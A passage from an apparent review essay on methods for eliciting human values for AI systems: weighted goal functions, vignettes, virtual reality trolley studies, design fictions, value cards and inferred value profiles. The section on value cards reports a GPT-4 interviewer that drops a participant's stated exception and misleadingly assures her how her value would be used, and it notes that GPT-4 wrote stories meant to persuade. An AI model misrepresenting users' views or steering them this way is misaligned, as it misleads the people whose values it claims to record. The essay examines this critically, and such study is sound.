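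The ratings show that participants consider both vulnerability and fair innings relevant, which the Moral Machine's choices could not show. But participants who rate relevance are reporting their own reasons, and people can be wrong about those. Someone might rate fair innings as relevant only because it appeared in the questionnaire.

### Augmented utilitarianism

Gros and colleagues want to use such attributes in an ethical goal function, a formula that scores the options open to an AI system so that it can choose the highest-scoring one. The idea belongs to a framework that Aliman and Kester (2019) proposed in *Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety*. Classical utilitarianism bases moral judgement only on an action's outcome, while augmented utilitarianism also includes who acts, what they do and how the people judging the event experience it. Despite its name, augmented utilitarianism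 is meant to help a society work out what it wants its AI systems to do, and is not a theory of what is right.

People's verdicts often depend on how an outcome comes about. The engineer objected to holding back healthy patients' results but not to reading the most worrying slides first, although those patients waited equally long under both designs. A formula that scored only the length of the wait could not reproduce her verdicts. This is a better argument for Aliman and Kester's framework than the one they give. They argue that scoring outcomes alone is dangerous, because a system told to make everyone flourish might kill everyone, since nobody would then be failing to flourish. Their argument is unconvincing because a formula that counted deaths as bad outcomes would also rule out the killing.

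The simplest goal function is a weighted sum:

U = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + …

In *Requisite Variety in Ethical Utility Functions for AI Value Alignment* (2019), Aliman and Kester explain how to combine the weights that different people give to attributes such as physical harm. In the formula, each u scores how well an option does on one attribute, and each w is the weight of that attribute. Each person divides a total weight of 1 among the attributes and chooses how the score should rise or fall with each one. The formula then adds up everyone's results. People don't have to agree on the weights, but they do have to agree on which attributes are acceptable, how to combine the weights, and how to check whether the result is good. Aliman and Kester also propose updating the function regularly, much as a democracy holds elections.

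Even the method of combining weights can determine the outcome. Suppose the engineer gives misses a weight of 0.95 and false alarms 0.05, a ratio of 19, while a pathologist chooses 0.8 and 0.2, a ratio of 4. They are considering a lower threshold that would avoid five misses but cause 50 more false alarms, or ten per miss avoided. The engineer favours the change and the pathologist opposes it. Adding their weights gives 1.75 and 0.25, a ratio of 7, so the team keeps the higher threshold. Averaging the two ratios would have given 11.5, and the team would have chosen the lower threshold.

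Relevance ratings also shouldn't be used directly as weights. In life-or-death scenarios, physical harm scored 4.61 and arrival time 1.99, which would make harm only about 2.3 times as important as punctuality, but participants generally said that safety should always come before arriving on time. Gros and colleagues don't treat the ratings as weights. They identify attributes that may belong in the function and leave lawmakers to decide which ones to include. Estimating weights would still require asking people to choose between options that trade one attribute against another.

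In *Moral programming* (2022), Aliman and Kester describe the framework as an empty scaffold. Users can fill it in for small systems, while the law should constrain what goes into systems that affect the public. Whoever fills it in has to answer the hardest moral questions, such as whose judgements count and whether a good result on one attribute can always make up for a bad one on another. Aliman and Kester allow legal rules to limit the function, so a hospital could forbid hiding results however much time that saved. But a description of what people want can't show that the rule is right.

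### What cases leave open

A feature that the researchers leave out can't receive a weight, however much people care about it. In a study by Jacobs and colleagues, such omissions may have affected when two groups would change a patient's HIV treatment. One group listed four harms of changing treatment needlessly and seven of failing to change it, and its threshold for changing treatment was 24%. The other listed seven harms of needless change and six of failing to change, and its threshold was 46%. The groups could give points only to harms that had been listed, though they may also have differed in other ways.

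Before writing the cases, researchers can reduce this problem by asking people which features matter. *Exploring public preferences and demand for ovarian cancer screening* (2025) started with 13 features from earlier research and cut them to four, partly by asking 100 members of the target population to rank them. Some cutting is unavoidable. *The attractiveness of jobs in the German care sector* (2022) cites advice to use no more than nine features and ten cases per person, because people given too much information get tired or fall back on simple rules.

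Leaving out a distinction can also hide strong views. In *The shallow of your smile*, Guerouaou, Vaiva and Aucouturier (2022) asked 303 people about a device that changes the emotion in a voice. Participants found it acceptable for users to hide the device's purpose from their listeners (6.1, where 5 was neutral) but unacceptable for someone to hide it from the user (3.3). The average across both kinds of lie was 4.7. If the researchers had asked only about "lying", they might have concluded that people were nearly indifferent.

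Order and wording can also influence verdicts. Van Loon and Decancq changed the order of the features between sets of cases, which stops one order from biasing the average. That doesn't help much with a single engineer, who sees her cases in only one order at a time. The team could show her the same cases again in a different order, or describe a 10% risk of disease as a 90% chance that the cell is healthy, and see whether she still switches at the same point.

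Even consistent verdicts can fit several principles. An engineer who flags every risk of 10% or more may be weighing harms to patients, protecting herself from blame, or following the rule at her last laboratory. New cases can help distinguish these explanations. If she stops flagging 10% risks when nobody could trace a miss back to the team, blame was probably part of the reason. If her threshold stays the same even when a biopsy becomes much more dangerous, she is probably following a fixed rule. Such tests can exclude only the principles that the team has thought of.

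Vignettes also leave out most of what a real situation contains, which has some advantages. *The Rationale for Consuming Cognitive Enhancement Drugs in University Students and Teachers* (2013) argues that people are less likely to give socially acceptable answers about a hypothetical case than about themselves. A threshold also applies to thousands of patients, and a vivid story about one of them can mislead. Jacobs and colleagues noticed that memorable patients could lead students to give more weight to harms such as stigma, while students might undervalue the less visible harm of spreading an infection.

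But some of what is missing from a vignette may be morally relevant. The engineer reads that a patient has a 10% risk and would wait six weeks for a biopsy. She doesn't see the patient's face or hear what those six weeks are like, and she might judge the case differently if she did.

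## Virtual reality and other immersive scenarios

Immersive scenarios show people details that a vignette leaves out, such as the setting and the other people present, and often make them act under time pressure instead of asking for a verdict. They could help elicit values because someone who has to imagine a situation from a few sentences may overlook things she would care about if she saw them. She may also call an act wrong and then do it. A team that collects only written verdicts would miss any priorities that show up only when people see the situation and have to act.

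Most of the evidence comes from virtual reality, in which participants, usually wearing a headset, experience computer-generated three-dimensional surroundings that respond to what they do. *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality* (Pucci and Gagliardi, 2025) reviews 29 papers, 26 of them empirical. Pucci and Gagliardi conclude that people generally make more utilitarian choices in virtual reality than in text, but the size of the difference and the explanations for it vary between studies.

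### Presence and ecological validity

Presence is the feeling of being in the place that a virtual environment shows. Ecological validity is how closely people's behaviour in a study matches what they would do in the real situation it represents. Presence may improve ecological validity but doesn't guarantee it. Someone on a virtual bridge may feel that she is there and still know that nobody will die and no police will come. Navarrete and colleagues, who built an early virtual trolley dilemma in 2012, accepted that real actions have much greater legal and emotional consequences. They saw virtual reality as a step between a questionnaire and real life.

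Real consequences can make a large difference to what people do. Patil, Cogoni and colleagues (2014), in *Affective basis of judgment-behavior discrepancy in virtual experiences of moral dilemmas*, cite an experiment in which people could gain money by letting someone else get hurt. The less context a description of the situation gave, the more people's judgements differed from what they did when the situation was real. Researchers can't make this comparison for dilemmas about killing, so nobody knows how closely virtual trolley dilemmas match real behaviour.

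### Levers and footbridges

Patil and colleagues tested 40 people aged 18 to 28 in two sessions, on average 102 days apart. In one session, participants read four dilemmas and judged whether it was appropriate to sacrifice one person to save two or five. In the other, they saw the same dilemmas in virtual reality and had ten seconds to act. In the train dilemma, they could press a button to divert a train towards one person, and then watched for eight seconds as it ran over whoever was on the track. The 34 participants included in the analysis made utilitarian choices 95% of the time on average in virtual reality and 76% in text. The virtual reality session used an ordinary 30-inch monitor, so a difference can appear without a headset.

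The order of the sessions mattered. Of the 19 people who read the dilemmas first, 11 made more utilitarian choices on the screen than in text, compared with four of the 15 who started with the screen. Half of the 34 participants made the utilitarian choice every time in both sessions, so they could not have become more utilitarian. About three-quarters of the decisions in text were utilitarian, although *Virtual Reality for Enhanced Ecological Validity and Experimental Control* describes the text dilemmas in this study as producing non-utilitarian decisions.

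The footbridge dilemma produced a much larger difference. Francis, Howard and colleagues (2016), in *Virtual Morality*, gave 20 people a headset that placed them on a footbridge behind a large man as a train approached. They had ten seconds to push him off with a joystick, and 14 of them (70%) did. Of another 20 people who read the dilemma, four (20%) said pushing was morally acceptable, and two said they would do it. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 60 members of the public, 63% of those with a headset pushed the man, while 10% of those who read the dilemma said pushing was acceptable.

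In these experiments, some people read the dilemma and others wore the headset, so the results can't show that anyone acted against their own judgement. In *Alcohol, empathy, and morality*, the same 48 people did both tasks. Pucci and Gagliardi's figures imply that 34 pushed the man in virtual reality and six gave the utilitarian answer in text, so at least 28 must have pushed him without endorsing this in the text version. Two-thirds of the participants had drunk alcohol, but it made no significant difference to their choices.

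Two other studies found smaller gaps. In *Would you do it?*, Niforatos, Palma and colleagues (2020) had 30 people decide whether to pull a lever in five versions of the trolley dilemma, both on paper and with a headset. *Physical Presence during Moral Action in Immersive Virtual Reality* compared people who read the footbridge dilemma with people who experienced it. The table gives the share of utilitarian answers in each study and the question people answered in the text version.

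| Study | Dilemma | Question in the text version | Virtual reality | Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patil and colleagues | Four dilemmas, including the train | Is it appropriate? | 95% | 76% |
| Niforatos and colleagues | Lever | Do you pull the lever? | 82% | 77% |
| Francis and colleagues, first experiment | Footbridge | Is it morally acceptable? | 70% | 20% |
| Francis and colleagues, second experiment | Footbridge | Is it morally acceptable? | 63% | 10% |
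| *Alcohol, empathy, and morality* | Footbridge | Is it morally acceptable? | 71% | 13% |
| *Physical Presence during Moral Action in Immersive Virtual Reality* | Footbridge | Is it morally acceptable? | 43% | 31% |

### Driving dilemmas

In *How does the method change what we measure?*, Sütfeld, Ehinger and colleagues (2019) found that the medium made little difference in driving dilemmas. Participants approached two obstacles, one in each lane, and chose which to spare. The obstacles were people of different ages and sexes and, in the first study, animals. In that study, 43 people wore a headset and 42 used a desktop monitor, and everyone saw both a realistic road and a version that replaced the scenery with text. In the second study, all 93 participants wore a headset, and the researchers varied the response time allowed.

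Participants spared children about 90% of the time, women about 60% and elderly people about 10%, and these rates differed little between formats. The clearest exception was in the second study, where participants valued elderly people more highly on the realistic road than in the text version but still rarely spared them.

These results don't necessarily conflict with those from the footbridge studies. Sütfeld and colleagues point out that the classic dilemmas force a choice between obeying a rule against killing and reducing the number of deaths, whereas traffic dilemmas mostly concern how people rank the possible victims. Immersion may have more effect on whether people break a rule to prevent deaths than on whether they would rather save a child or a pensioner. The driving studies also had people make the same kind of choice in every format, while the footbridge studies compared what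 people did with what they called acceptable.

### Why people push

One of several explanations the studies offer for the footbridge results is that participants could see the victims. Patil and colleagues and Francis and colleagues both draw on Cushman's account to suggest that seeing people about to die makes the outcome matter more than the wrongness of the action. In the first dilemma of each of Patil and colleagues' sessions, three of 33 people refused to sacrifice anyone when the dilemma was on the screen, compared with ten when it was in text. They had not yet watched anyone die, so the sight of bodies can't explain the difference, though the sight of people in danger might. In *Physical Presence during Moral Action*, participants who had used virtual reality were also more likely to say they had thought about the consequences for the people involved.

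Other results count against this explanation. Pucci and Gagliardi describe an experiment that made the deaths on the track easier to see and hear, but this did not significantly change how many participants pushed. In *Simulating Moral Actions*, one group pushed with a robotic handle and could not see the victims. According to the review, 54% still pushed, while 41% gave the utilitarian answer in text. That gap is much smaller than the one in the original experiments, so seeing the victims may be only part of the cause.

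The wording of the question may also matter. The smallest gap in the table comes from the study in which people said on paper what they would do, rather than what was acceptable. Patil and colleagues cite earlier research in which people were more willing to say they would do something than to call it acceptable. But Francis and colleagues asked both questions, and only 10% of readers said they would push the man. Either people are poor at predicting what they would do in virtual reality, or something about the simulation encouraged them to push.

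The simulation gave participants some encouragement to push. Before the dilemma, they had practised pushing a virtual object when they heard a tone. On the bridge, a voice told them that "if you want to save the people" they could push the large person, and that if they were going to push him, they should do it now. The voice did not mention that he would die, whereas the written version did. The participants may have done what they thought the experiment called for, as some students in the dumbfounding interviews did.

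Francis and colleagues checked whether people were treating the dilemma as a game. Answering written dilemmas with a joystick instead of a keyboard made no difference, and participants who played more video games were no more likely to push. Neither check is conclusive. The first did not include the voice or the practice task, and the second would show no difference if everyone treated the simulation as a game, however often they played video games.

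A second experiment by Niforatos and colleagues gives more reason to suspect that participants behaved as if they were playing a game. Another 30 people interrogated a man who had planted bombs. They chose physical torture 2.1% of the time on paper and 7.5% in virtual reality, and a mixture of methods 0.8% of the time on paper and 8.8% in virtual reality. The virtual room contained a table of sharp instruments, and participants who tortured the man more than three times could then torture his innocent wife. Video games often reward players in this way for trying everything, so some participants may have wanted to see what would happen next.

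Time pressure is a weaker explanation for the footbridge results because Francis and colleagues gave people ten seconds to answer in both formats. Patil and colleagues let people read the text at their own pace, but participants who made utilitarian choices had similar response times in both sessions after the researchers adjusted for general differences between reading and watching.

Extreme time pressure affects what people do. Pucci and Gagliardi describe a driving simulation in which 32 people had two seconds to react and could barely see the road ahead. When they could hit either five pedestrians or one, only 43% hit the one. When the other lane was empty, only 62.5% avoided the five. The rest almost certainly didn't believe it was better to kill five people than nobody. They ran out of time or didn't see the empty lane, so a researcher would be badly wrong to treat their behaviour as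 a preference.

The first-person viewpoint makes participants responsible for what happens. In a small study from the review, 15 people faced crashes as drivers and as passengers in a self-driving car. They felt more responsible and more upset as drivers, but in both roles they tended to choose the option with less overall harm. Physical contact did not put people off pushing either. In the second experiment of *Simulating Moral Actions*, 25 people could push a sculpture built to feel like a person, and 56% did, compared with 63% of the earlier group, which had used a joystick.

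None of these explanations accounts for all the results. The simulations differed from the texts in several ways at once, so the larger gaps may have several causes. A fairer test would give two groups the same information and question, with no voice suggesting what to do, and vary only whether they read about the scene or experienced it in a simulation.

### Emotional arousal

If immersion works through emotion, measures of arousal such as sweating and heart rate might show how. Greene's dual-process theory predicts that stronger emotion should make people less willing to sacrifice someone. Navarrete and colleagues tested 293 people in a virtual trolley dilemma and found that, as predicted, those who were more aroused made fewer utilitarian choices. Patil and colleagues found that virtual reality was more arousing than text but produced more utilitarian choices. In the footbridge experiments,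 heart rate rose by about five beats a minute in virtual reality, but the size of a person's increase did not predict whether they pushed.

The two studies disagree partly because Navarrete and colleagues compared calmer and more aroused people within a single format, while Patil and colleagues compared two formats. Only 5% of the virtual choices in Patil's study were non-utilitarian, too few to show whether the people who refused to sacrifice anyone were more aroused.

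The timing of the measurements is another problem. Patil and colleagues measured sweating both while participants chose and while they watched people die, and the text session had no equivalent to watching the deaths. They tried to remove general differences between the formats by subtracting the arousal produced by control scenes, in which a train could hit either a person or some empty boxes. But everyone saved the person, so nobody died there. The extra arousal may therefore have been a reaction to the deaths, in which case it could not have caused the choices. Francis and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in their heart-rate measurements.

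### Drawings and animations

A scenario can be immersive without putting the viewer in the middle of the action. In *Moral Attribute Elicitation for Automated Vehicles*, Gros, Kester and colleagues (2025) tested whether people's ratings of the relevance of moral attributes in traffic depend on how they see the scene. They showed black-and-white drawings of scenarios to 103 participants, mostly students. About a year later, they showed another 101 people 3D animations of the same scenarios on a flat screen. Both groups also read a description.

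The researchers avoided first-person virtual reality because they wanted participants to judge what the car should do as impartial observers. They feared that participants placed in the driver's seat or on the crossing would judge from the driver's or pedestrian's point of view. They drew on Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which people choose rules without knowing what position they will occupy. The animations therefore showed each scene from above the car and from behind the pedestrian.

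Gros and colleagues conclude that animations make people more utilitarian than drawings do. In ordinary driving scenarios, people who watched animations rated the relevance of damage to the car at 3.11 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.81 for those who saw drawings. They rated physical harm slightly higher (3.77 against 3.58). In life-or-death scenarios, animation viewers gave more weight to whether the pedestrian was responsible for the danger (3.55 against 3.12).

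That conclusion goes beyond the ratings. Participants did not choose between harming more people and harming fewer, and someone who believes in strict rules against killing would also call physical harm relevant. The animations also raised the ratings for social status, which is hard to explain as a concern for reducing harm. A more modest reading is that people paid more attention to what they could see, such as a vulnerable pedestrian. The relevance of "fair innings", which is not visible on a screen, did not rise.

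The comparison can't show which feature of the animations changed the ratings, because the animations had movement, colour, depth and a detailed background, all of which the drawings lacked. Gros and colleagues acknowledge this and attribute the differences to the whole presentation, not to 3D alone. The two groups also took part a year apart, so they may have differed in other ways.

Animations seemed to help people connect the scenarios with real driving. Participants judged the animated scenarios relevant to decisions by automated cars 75% of the time, against 62% for the drawings. But the animations may also have made scenes with a low risk of harm look dangerous, since participants correctly recognised these scenes only 50% of the time, against 60% for the drawings.

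At the end, 65 of the 101 people who watched animations thought the list of attributes was complete, compared with 52 of the 103 who saw drawings. Gros and colleagues take this as a sign of better understanding. It could also mean that a vivid scene makes people less likely to wonder what is missing. Eight people in each group suggested relevant new attributes, so the animations didn't help the researchers find more.

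### Everyday traffic

Most of these scenarios involve a death that nobody can prevent, but an automated car will spend far more of its time changing lanes, merging and approaching junctions. Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues (2026), in *Goodness behind a wheel*, propose studying these everyday situations instead. Small decisions are worth studying in their own right and can also lead to the emergencies that other researchers start with.

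The scenarios vary the driver's character, whether the driver obeys the traffic rules, and whether there is a collision. For example, a driver may be speeding because a passenger needs a hospital or because the driver is drunk. The first study analysed ratings from 457 professional ethicists, of whom 231 read the scenarios and 226 watched video clips. The second study recruited people without training in ethics and included scenes they could look around in every direction.

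The driver's character strongly and consistently influenced how acceptable people found the driving. Obeying the rules and avoiding a collision had less reliable effects. The ethicists tended to agree about these cases even when they favoured different moral theories. The format changed the effects in mixed ways, and Cecchini and colleagues suggest that text and video may suit different kinds of moral information. For example, text can state that a driver is drunk, while video has to show it.

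The finding about character is hard to apply to an automated car, which has no motives to judge. Cecchini and colleagues suggest that people may instead judge how it accelerates, brakes and treats other road users. A car that edges towards people on a crossing may seem like a bully even if it never hits anyone.

### Which response should a system follow?

When people answer differently in text and in virtual reality, the virtual reality answer can seem closer to their real values, because people tend to trust actions more than words. Pucci and Gagliardi quote a group of driving researchers who argue that ethical rules for a system should come from human decisions made in the same context. Niforatos and colleagues go further and propose training AI systems on choices people make in virtual reality.

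But an AI system acts in a different context from a person. A driver with two seconds to react may panic, while the people who design an automated car have months to decide how it should behave. People also sometimes act in ways they don't endorse. In *Physical Presence during Moral Action*, some participants in virtual reality said they had acted by mistake or on impulse, a reason nobody gave on paper. A system trained on the virtual reality choices in the bomber experiment would have learned to use more physical torture than one trained on the paper answers, and probably few participants would consider that an improvement.

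A virtual choice can also be too easy. In one driving study from the review, 70% of participants were willing to sacrifice themselves to save five to seven pedestrians. They lost nothing by doing so, and probably fewer would buy a car that made the same choice.

Written judgements don't automatically deserve priority either. Someone may call pushing the man unacceptable because that is what a decent person is supposed to say, or because she never pictured the five people on the track. If seeing them teaches her something that matters to her, her later answer is better informed. Participants in Patil's study who started with the virtual session mostly gave consistent answers when they read the dilemmas months later. They may have learned something from the session or wanted to agree with their earlier choices. The researchers did not ask them which answer they stood by.

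Suppose the engineer in the cell project chooses a low threshold after studying a table of errors. She then spends ten minutes in a virtual clinic, where a healthy woman learns that she needs a biopsy, and afterwards asks for a higher threshold. The scene may have taught her how frightening the wait is, but it may also have made her forget the patients whose cancers the higher threshold would miss, because it didn't show any of them.

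The team can test these possibilities. It could show the engineer a second scene, in which a patient learns that the software missed her cancer, and see whether the engineer changes her mind again. It could also give a colleague a written account of everything in the first scene. If he raises the threshold about as much as she did, the information was probably responsible for her change. If he doesn't, watching the scene may have moved her, and she can decide on another day whether she wants that to influence her choice of threshold.

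The team should follow the answer she still accepts after seeing both scenes and the full table of errors. If her answers still depend on which scene she saw last, she has no settled view for the team to follow.

### Distress, cost and the missing builders

The realism that makes virtual reality useful can also harm participants. Pucci and Gagliardi describe critics who worry that convincing simulations could traumatise people or change their behaviour long afterwards. They propose an equivalence principle, by which it is wrong to put someone through an experience in a simulation that feels real if it would be wrong to do so in reality. They object to the footbridge scenario in particular because it trains participants to see another person's body as a tool.

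The same critics argue that many existing simulations are not realistic enough. In Patil's dilemmas, for example, participants viewed the tracks from above and went through eight scenarios in quick succession, as if in a video game. The two criticisms conflict, because a more convincing simulation is better evidence of real behaviour but also more likely to hurt participants. Design projects can avoid much of this problem because they rarely need to simulate a killing. Even so, a scene about a cancer diagnosis could upset an engineer whose father has just had one, so she should know beforehand what it contains and be able to stop at any point.

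Virtual reality is also expensive. It usually requires special equipment, laboratory space and trained staff, which keeps samples small. One team avoided the laboratory by recruiting 33 people who already owned headsets. Everyone who faced the lever dilemma pulled the lever, and 60% of those who faced the footbridge dilemma pushed, much as in the laboratory studies. But people who own headsets are an unusual group, and someone still has to build every scene. Varying four features of a case can require 256 versions, which are far easier to write as vignettes than to program as virtual clinics.

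None of the studies described here tested the people who build AI systems. The closest one in Pucci and Gagliardi tested paramedics and fire service commanders, who made utilitarian choices in the footbridge dilemma about as often as other people. But their heart rates rose less, and they felt less regret after pushing someone. Experience of emergencies may have affected how they coped with the decision without changing what they decided.

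Builders could also differ because an engineer who works with simulations every day may look for the programmers' mistakes, or try to find the option the programmers want her to take. A team could learn something about this without a headset by having half of its engineers read about a recall appointment and the other half watch a short film of it, then comparing the thresholds the two groups choose.

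## Interviews, role-play and written rules

After an engineer has judged a hundred vignettes, someone still has to turn her verdicts into a written rule that her team can build from and other people can apply to cases she has never seen. She can word it herself with the help of good questions, or an interviewer or language model can suggest wording and ask whether it fits. Suggested wording is often clearer than her own, but she may accept it because it is well written, much as people in choice blindness experiments accepted answers they had not given.

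### Ethical theories as prompts

Bednar and Spiekermann (2022), in *Eliciting Values for Technology Design with Moral Philosophy*, tested whether moral philosophy can supply the questions. Their 71 participants were master's students in information systems, with training in both business and computing. Each analysed one of three products: a smart teddy bear, an app for bicycle couriers, or a platform for seeing a doctor online. After lectures on three ethical theories, they answered a question drawn from each:

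- Utilitarianism: what consequences could widespread use of the product have for the people it affects?
- Virtue ethics: which virtues or vices could widespread use encourage in those people?
- Duty-based ethics: which of your own maxims, if you would want everyone to follow them, would the product support or harm?

Participants described each effect and named the value involved. The researchers then sorted the values into virtues, things good in themselves (such as health), and things good as a means (such as efficiency).

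| Question about | Ideas concerning values | Most common kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Consequences | 583 | Good as a means (47%), good in themselves (47%) |
| Character | 386 | Virtues (66%) |
| Duty | 295 | Good in themselves (57%) |

The question about character brought out 44 of the 47 virtues in the study. Participants suggested, for example, that a child who always has a talking bear for company might become less brave. The question about duty produced values that the others rarely did, such as freedom and equality, but for each product, more than half the participants also named privacy. Bednar and Spiekermann suspect some were repeating what everyone talks about. They also report that environmental values were almost absent, although their appendix shows that a quarter of participants mentioned environmental protection for the bear and a quarter did for the courier app.

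Everyone answered the questions in the same order, so people may have been tired or short of ideas by the time they reached the question about duty. The order probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because in a pilot study where different people answered different questions, the question about consequences also produced the most ideas and the one about duty the fewest. But the researchers did not compare the three questions with a plain one such as "What could go wrong?", so it is unclear how much basing the questions on philosophy helped.

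Participants wrote their own answers, so nobody had suggested answers to them. But a question about vices will make people think of vices, whether or not they care about them. In the cell project, the question about character might lead the engineer to realise that pathologists could stop looking closely at cells the software hasn't flagged. To find out how much this matters to her, the team could ask whether she would accept a slower system to prevent it.

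### Unfinished stories

An older approach is to have people finish a story. In *Enabling Value Sensitive AI Systems through Participatory Design Fictions*, Liao and Muller (2019) wrote unfinished stories about future AI products, each ending at a decision. In one, parents ordering a robot nanny for their baby from a website have to choose features such as its personality and gender. Liao and Muller tried the method with six volunteers and in a short workshop. People who were interviewed explained their choices, while those who wrote alone said more about what happened afterwards. Participants raised concerns specific to childcare, such as whether the robot would share the family's language and habits.

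Another story was about whether the owner of an apple orchard should use robots or migrant workers. Participants rejected the choice and suggested, for example, hiring people to pick the most expensive apples and using robots for the rest. They could not have given that answer in a vignette with two options. The method's weakness is that people can write an interesting ending without wanting it to happen, so an interviewer would have to ask whether they would make the same choice themselves.

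### From a slogan to a value card

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) had a language model conduct the interviews. They recruited 500 Americans, chosen to represent the country by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant picked one of three contentious messages a user might send to ChatGPT. In one, a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what she should do. A chatbot based on GPT-4 then asked the participant what ChatGPT should consider in its reply.

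People often answer such questions with a slogan or a rule. The researchers wanted something more specific, so they defined a value more narrowly than usual. For them, a value is a set of things a person pays attention to when choosing, where paying attention to them is part of living well and not just a way of getting something else. Someone choosing a restaurant for dinner with a close friend may check that it is open and that it suits an intimate conversation. Only the second check expresses a value in this sense.

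The chatbot worked towards a list of such things in several steps:

1. It asked what the person pays attention to when making this kind of choice.
2. If the person gave a slogan or rule, it could ask what good thing the rule was there to protect.
3. If the person got stuck, it could ask about a time when they had lived by the value, or about someone they admired for doing so.
4. It checked that the items on the list mattered for their own sake, then wrote a value card with a title, a short summary and the list. The person could ask for changes.

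Cards can distinguish values that share a name. The researchers give three examples that could all be called honesty. One is about matching claims to the evidence, another about avoiding misunderstandings, and the third about speaking in a way that feels true to oneself.

97% of participants reached a card, and the whole process took a median of 15 minutes. Participants also read stories, written by GPT-4, about people who moved from one value to another, and said whether each person had become wiser. The researchers used the answers to build a "moral graph", which links 85 values and is meant to show an AI system which value to apply in which context. About 89% of participants felt well represented, and 89% thought their own value had a fair place in the graph.

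However, the researchers instructed GPT-4 to make each change look like a gain in wisdom. Participants may have agreed because the story was persuasive, a risk that Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge. They could measure this effect by giving some participants an equally persuasive story in which the person changes in the opposite direction.

### A card without its exception

The completion rate measures the share of people who reached a card, not whether the card was right. In a transcript the researchers published, a woman begins by saying that abortion is murder and that the girl should do what Jesus would want. The chatbot asks about her own life. She recalls a time at college when she thought she was pregnant and would have had an abortion, and says her faith has matured since. The chatbot then offers her a card called "Religious Adherence", under which ChatGPT should help users adhere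 to their religious beliefs.

She accepts the card for Christians only, because encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist to follow their faith would violate her own. The chatbot tells her that the card would not guide conversations with all users and asks if she is satisfied with it as it is, and she says no. It asks again, only about her own conversations with ChatGPT, and she replies, "Yes but only with fellow Christians." The chatbot then thanks her for submitting her value.

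The card's wording left out the exception she had insisted on. The chatbot's assurance was also misleading, because the project was collecting values to guide a model that many people would use. A human interviewer could make the same mistakes, but a chatbot can repeat them in hundreds of interviews before anyone reads a transcript.

Other participants may have accepted cards too easily. When the software matched someone's value to an existing card, it showed them that card instead of a new one, and 95% of people said the card represented them well. Perhaps they shared a value with a stranger, or they would have accepted any sensible card on the right subject.

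An interviewer can test a card by applying it to a new case. For example, the interviewer could have asked the woman whether ChatGPT should suggest that a Muslim girl with the same question talk to her imam. The "Religious Adherence" card implies that it should, but the woman would presumably have said no, which would have exposed the mistake. Showing her a few other cards that she ought to reject would also help.

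The three researchers have since developed the theory behind the cards with a larger group. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue that companies, markets and governments need richer descriptions of values as much as AI systems do. A ranking of preferences can show that someone puts work before family, but not whether the reason is ambition or pressure from others. They want descriptions that include such reasons, and cite the approach behind the value cards as an existing example. But they describe such work as mostly theoretical so far, with few implementations, so the paper adds little evidence that the cards capture what people value.

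### Profiles from a role-playing game

De Ninno and colleagues had ten people aged 21 to 66 play a game about digital privacy in two groups, without asking them to name any values. The players played as themselves, while a researcher described the scenes and spoke for the other characters. In one scene, a concierge asks for help setting up an email account and choosing a secure password. The players must decide whether to spend time on him, without knowing that he has information they need. They could ask ChatGPT for advice during the game, and they wrote down their reasons in a diary. Afterwards, they discussed how the game compared with their own lives.

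The researchers then gave GPT-4o instructions and background material from anthropology and had it write a prose profile of each player. One player knew that sharing an email address was risky but gave in when the others insisted, and later said, "I shouldn't have done it". The profile describes this conflict, which a privacy score would not have shown. Some players who had called themselves cautious took risks in the game and noticed the contradiction only afterwards.

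A few days later, each of the ten players answered ten yes/no questions about new situations, such as whether they would scan a QR code outside a café to get a discount. The model predicted 81% of the answers correctly. Accuracy fell to 68% without the anthropological material, and to 51% with only a record of what each player had said and done. The test had only 100 answers, and the researchers had used GPT to write the questions from the game's own scenarios, so the new situations were similar to the old ones. They also didn't compare the model with simply guessing that everyone would choose the cautious option.

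Even an accurate prediction wouldn't show that a profile had captured a value. The player who gave in to the group may well do so again, despite regretting it. Another player shared an email address to see what would happen next in the story, and that choice may reveal little about how they treat real emails.

De Ninno and colleagues tested the profiles only by prediction, though they would like later studies to refine them with feedback. A further test would be to give each player two unnamed profiles, their own and someone else's, and ask which is theirs. The player could then cross out anything they wouldn't want a system to act on.

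### Values inferred from chats

Yun and colleagues asked 20 people to judge what a language model had inferred from a month of their chats. The model answered five questions in each person's voice, including one about what wealthy people owe society. It wrote four versions of each answer. One was based on the person's chats, one on their questionnaire scores, and two were misleading alternatives based on random values and the opposite of the person's apparent values. Participants rated each version from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me) without knowing what it was based on.

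Participants had written three of the five questions themselves, to find out whether they would get on with someone. On these, the answers based on chats scored 4.8 on average, those based on the questionnaire 4.6, the random ones 3.7 and the opposite ones 2.3. People could therefore usually tell when an answer was wrong for them. But even the random answers scored slightly above the middle of the scale, partly because some were pleasant and general enough to suit almost anyone, so a team that shows people a single description and gets mild agreement learns very little. The ratings also reflected both an answer's content and its wording, so familiar phrasing could raise the score.

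The model's explanations could lead people to contradict their own questionnaire answers. One man had said in the questionnaire that his country's security was important to him (5 out of 6). The model gave him a 2 because he had never mentioned the subject in his chats, with the explanation that it wasn't something he thought about. He read this and said, "this one is really true". He may have learned something about himself, but people can care about their country's security without bringing it up in casual conversation. Another man rejected a similar inference about nature, which he had rated 6 and the model 2. He thought his comments about meditation should have counted.

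In a blind comparison, 15 of the 20 participants preferred a chart of their values based on their own questionnaire answers to one based on the model's inferences. Even so, 13 were convinced by the end that AI can understand human values. The participants were all in their twenties and came through the researchers' own networks, so other people might react differently. An interviewer could also show people an equally fluent explanation for the opposite score, to test whether the first one persuaded them only because it was fluent.

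### What written criteria miss

Even a description that someone rightly recognises may leave out part of what guides their judgements. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much written criteria leave out when people judge creative and professional work. They did not study moral judgements. They collected 2.8 million texts and 317 million real judgements of them, such as votes for jokes, decisions to accept academic papers, and awards for short stories. They used these to create 42 prediction tasks in seven fields.

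For each task, they compared three ways of predicting which texts people had preferred:

- Programs checked things that a computer can count or run, such as how many failing software tests a change to the code had fixed.
- Written criteria added qualities that are easier to describe than to count, such as whether a paper compares its method with suitable alternatives. A language model scored each text on these.
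- A trained model learned directly from the texts and people's judgements of them, and could also use the scores from the other two methods.

The articulability gap is the part of people's shared preferences that the trained model predicts and the stated criteria do not.

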